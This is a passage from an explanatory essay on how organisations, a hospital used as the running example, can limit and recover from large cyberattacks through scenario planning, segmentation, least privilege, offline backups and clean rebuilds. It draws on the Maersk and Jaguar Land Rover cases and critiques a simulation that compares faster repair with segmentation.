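Planners can answer Schneier's objection by preparing for a short list of plausible scenarios instead of the worst thing they can imagine. For example, the hospital could plan for losing its network for two weeks, an intruder controlling its login system, or a malicious update from a supplier. It would then choose the plan with the lowest total of cost and expected losses, among those that keep its losses survivable in every listed scenario.

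A list of worst cases can still include far-fetched scenarios. A reasonable test is whether a scenario has happened to a similar organisation or would follow from the failure of a single known component. Two weeks without a network easily passes. A harder case comes from a reader of the economist Robin Hanson's essay *The Coming Hackastrophe* (2026), which predicts a few years in which attackers could cheaply hack most software. The reader's firm was planning for all its internet-connected PCs to be down for months, and was setting some machines aside offline. Keeping a few spare machines costs little enough to be justified even if the firm thinks the scenario very unlikely, but rebuilding the whole business around it would not be justified.

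A plan for a known kind of loss can apply even when the cause is unexpected. Few people had expected AI to find a weakness in widely used encryption in 2026, but agencies had spent years preparing for quantum computers to do so. Whitehouse said the discovery was "broadly speaking in the set of scenarios that we were contemplating".

### Segmentation and least privilege

On an undivided network of 1,000 machines, an intruder who controls one can try to attack the other 999. A hospital can segment its network by putting its scanners, blood laboratory, staff laptops and public website on separate networks, with firewalls between them. The firewalls block everything by default, and staff allow only the connections the work requires. A scanner may send pictures to the image archive, for example, but may not contact a laptop or the internet.

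Suppose there are ten networks of 100 machines each, and an intruder in one has an independent 10% chance of getting into each of the others directly. The intruder reaches 190 machines on average. But if every firewall is the same model and the intruder has an exploit for it, all 1,000 are within reach again.

Firewalls also do little good if one password works everywhere. In June 2017 NotPetya, the most damaging cyberattack of its time, spread from the update system of a Ukrainian tax program to companies in more than 65 countries. Inside a company, it used a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched three months earlier and collected passwords from the memory of each machine it infected. If an administrator had logged in to one unpatched machine, NotPetya could use that administrator's password to get into fully patched ones.

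Least privilege reduces this danger because fewer people hold such passwords. If 200 employees have administrator passwords that work on every machine, and each has a 1% chance a year of losing theirs to an attacker, the chance that at least one will is 87%. With five such employees, it is 5%. The same rule applies to programs. The hospital's public website, for example, needs to read free appointment times but not medical records.

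These measures cost more in labour than in equipment. Somebody has to find out which connections the hospital uses, and a mistake can cut off a machine that a doctor needs. Staff who find the rules too strict will ask for exceptions, and after a few years these may leave the network nearly as open as before.

### Backups and clean rebuilds

Backups let an organisation recover data that an attacker has destroyed or scrambled, but only if the attacker can't reach them. *Do not be surprised if LessWrong gets hacked* (2026), by an administrator of the discussion site LessWrong, notes that gangs who hold large organisations to ransom usually try to reach all the backups before revealing themselves. The administrator, a software engineer and not a security specialist, describes object lock, a storage feature that prevents even the account's owner from deleting a file for a set period. A simpler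 defence is to copy the data to a drive and then unplug the drive.

One reader of the post recommends buying about five drives and testing the oldest before overwriting it with each new backup. If a hospital did this weekly, its oldest copy would be about a month old. An intruder who had quietly altered records for two months would have tainted every copy, so the hospital should also keep a few older copies permanently. Testing matters because a backup that nobody has tried to restore may be incomplete. Restoring also takes time, almost 12 days for 100 terabytes of scans at 100 megabytes a second.

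An intruder may have left back doors in any machine they controlled, and restoring a full backup of that machine would restore the back doors too. Staff therefore erase the machine, reinstall its software from a copy the intruder could not have altered, and then restore the data. They also replace every password and secret key, as Alpine did after attackers targeted its GitLab server.

Defenders usually restore the login system first, because most machines are useless until staff can log in. The shipping company Maersk nearly lost the ability to do this in 2017. According to Andy Greenberg's account in *Wired* the following year, Maersk stored its user accounts on about 150 servers that copied changes to one another. The NotPetya malware wiped all of them except one in Ghana, which survived because a power cut had taken it offline. Copying between servers protected Maersk against the failure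 of one machine, but not against malware that could attack them all at once.

### How Maersk and Jaguar Land Rover recovered

Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said that the company reinstalled 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days. He estimated that this would normally take six months, CIO Dive reports. Deloitte's *Delivering sustainable transformation* gives five weeks for rebuilding Maersk's "entire technology estate". The two figures probably measure different stages, since a company can have most of its machines running long before it has restored everything. Deloitte sent more than 130 people to help. Giving 1,000 firms that much help in the same month would take 130,000 specialists.

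In the meantime, Maersk's employees worked by hand. SecurityWeek's *Maersk Reinstalled 50,000 Computers After NotPetya Attack* reports that they handled 80% of the usual volume this way, although a ship carrying at least 10,000 containers docked somewhere every 15 minutes. They had not rehearsed this, and the Los Angeles Times' *Cyberattack cost Maersk as much as $300 million and disrupted operations* (2017) describes them improvising with WhatsApp, Twitter and Post-it notes. The 80% figure comes from Maersk's chairman and doesn't show how many containers arrived late or in the wrong place. But the company survived comfortably, and its *Annual Report 2017* (2018) put that year's revenue growth at 13%.

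Jaguar Land Rover (JLR), Britain's largest carmaker, fared worse. JLR's *Statement on Cyber Incident* (2025) says the company shut down its systems to limit the damage. This was also containment, but of the most expensive kind, and it severely disrupted production and sales. By 25 September, JLR had increased its capacity to process invoices so it could pay suppliers, and was returning its main parts warehouse to full operation so garages could repair customers' cars. The last production lines restarted more than six weeks after the attack, according to Autocar's *Production at all JLR plants now back online following cyber attack*.

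| | Maersk, 2017 | JLR, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Type of attack | Software that destroyed data | Not disclosed |
| Work during the outage | About 80% of normal volume, by hand | No car production for five weeks |
| Main recovery | PCs and servers in ten days | All production lines in over six weeks |
| Full recovery | Five weeks | Expected after four months |
| Cost | $250–300 million to Maersk | About £1.9 billion to the whole economy |

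BBC News' *JLR hack is costliest cyber attack in UK history, say analysts* reports that the Cyber Monitoring Centre, a non-profit that grades attacks by their financial impact, estimated the cost of the JLR attack at £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion. It adds that the researchers had to make assumptions because JLR had not disclosed the type of attack. The insurance industry, which funds the centre according to DW, may gain if companies worry more about cyberattacks. However, the centre's earlier estimate for attacks on British shops was lower than the victims' own figure, so there is no obvious sign of exaggeration.

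The two cases suggest that working by hand can save a business whose main work is physical and simple to describe. A crane can still lift a container if somebody writes the container's number on paper. A modern car factory depends on computers to bring thousands of different parts to the right place in the right order, and paper can't easily replace them. A hospital is in between. Nurses can record temperatures on paper, but radiologists can't look at a digital scan without a working computer. For each job, the hospital should decide in advance whether staff can do it by hand, for how long, and what they will need, such as printed patient lists, and then have them try it for a day.

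JLR bore more than half the cost of the attack on it, and the rest fell on about 5,000 businesses in its supply chain and on local economies. Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2023), in *Pirates without borders*, found that the initial drop in profits at firms hit by NotPetya grew fourfold as the disruption spread to their customers. Customers with fewer alternative suppliers lost more, while cash reserves and bank credit helped firms cope. As well as backups, a worst-case plan should therefore include a second supplier and a line of credit, which a firm can arrange without knowing anything about its supplier's software.

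### Faster repair or more segmentation

In June 2026, Faghani used a simulation to compare faster repairs with dividing the network, for a company that can afford only one. The simulation ran 260 connected systems over 70 time steps. The comparison used a hub-dominated network, in which a few systems, like a hospital's login server, connect to many others. In the simulation, AI finds flaws eight times faster than before, programmers keep adding new ones, and staff can repair only a limited number at each step.

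Unrepaired flaws do harm in two ways. They make a system more likely to fall to a direct attack, and they help an intruder to spread. Each compromised system i adds to the danger for a connected system j at a rate of

c · w · (1 − S) · (1 − exp(−ζB)),

where c is the chance that an attacker controls i, w the strength of the connection, S the strength of segmentation between the two, B the number of unrepaired flaws in j, and ζ a number that sets how much those flaws matter.

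Faghani ran four strategies 32 times each: doing nothing extra, doubling the capacity for repair, weakening every connection by 60%, and doing both. With nothing extra, the largest connected group of compromised systems covered 84% of the network. The table gives the results for the other three. Risk is the share of the network that attackers control, weighted by how important each system is.

| | Risk | Unrepaired flaws per system | Largest compromised group | Steps until attackers control 20% |
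|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled repair | 0.657 | 0.33 | 59% | 2.4 |
| Segmentation | 0.828 | 0.88 | 79% | 1.8 |
| Both | 0.623 | 0.34 | 55% | 2.4 |

According to the abstract, segmentation can reduce the spread of compromise more effectively than faster repair in hub-dominated networks. But in these results, doubled repair beat segmentation on every measure, including the size of the largest compromised group, which segmentation should reduce most. Adding segmentation to doubled repair lowered the risk by only about 5%. The risk figures do match the abstract's other claim, that doing both works best.

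Faghani's results don't show that segmentation is a poor investment for a real company. Faghani invented the parameters and warns against reading the results as real probabilities of compromise. Even the best strategy lost a fifth of the network within three of the 70 steps, so the simulated attack may be far more severe than most real attacks. The simulation also leaves out cost, and doubling a repair team may cost much more or much less than cutting connections by 60%.

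The model's design also favours repair. Repairing flaws reduces both direct attacks and spread, while segmentation reduces only spread. Nobody in the simulation removes intruders, and the update rule can raise a system's chance of compromise but never lower it, so segmentation can only delay the spread.

Faghani's separate mathematical analysis does include removing intruders, and segmentation looks better there. An intrusion dies out if each compromised system leads to fewer than roughly one new compromise before defenders clean it. Cutting every connection by 60% would lower that number from two to 0.8, which ends the intrusion, but would lower it from five only to two, so the intrusion would keep growing. Segmentation could therefore stop an attack in one company and do very little in another, depending on how connected the company's systems were beforehand and how quickly its staff remove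 intruders. Nobody has published those numbers for real companies facing AI attackers.

### What containment can't do

Firewalls, backup systems and login servers are also software and have their own flaws. In October 2026 attackers used the PHP flaws to take over Palo Alto Networks firewalls. An attacker who controls the firewall between two networks can read the traffic that passes through it and rewrite its rules. The hospital should therefore patch its firewalls before almost everything else and make sure that nobody can change their settings from the internet. It should also keep at least one safeguard that doesn't depend on software, such as a backup drive in a locked drawer, which an attacker can't erase even after taking over every machine in the building.

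Backups can restore deleted files, but they can't undo the theft of confidential data. If thieves copy a hospital's psychiatric records, a perfect recovery plan can have the hospital running the next day, but the thieves can still sell the records. Segmentation and least privilege can reduce how much the thieves get, but the hospital can be sure a record won't be stolen from it only if it doesn't hold that record.

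LessWrong's readers argued about whether the site should keep users' private messages indefinitely, as it does now. An administrator had written that the team had no immediate plans to change the site's security, since it was not a valuable target. Gwern, a commenter, replied that leaks are irreversible and that the site should email users a copy of their old messages and then delete them. A member of the site's team put the chance of a hacker publishing everyone's messages below 5%, and thought that deleting them would annoy people who expected to find them years later. As a compromise, someone suggested that the team delete the messages quickly if other platforms began to suffer such leaks, or if the risk came to look much higher than 5%. The reply was that something like that seemed reasonable, but the argument over the 5% figure continued.

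That compromise would avoid the drawbacks of deletion for now, but it would work only if attackers hit other sites first. If one new exploit hits many sites on the same day, as it could when they share software, the warning will come too late. A hospital has less choice, because doctors need old records and the law often requires it to keep them. It can still move former patients' records to storage with no network connection, so that a doctor who needs one has to ask a person to fetch it.
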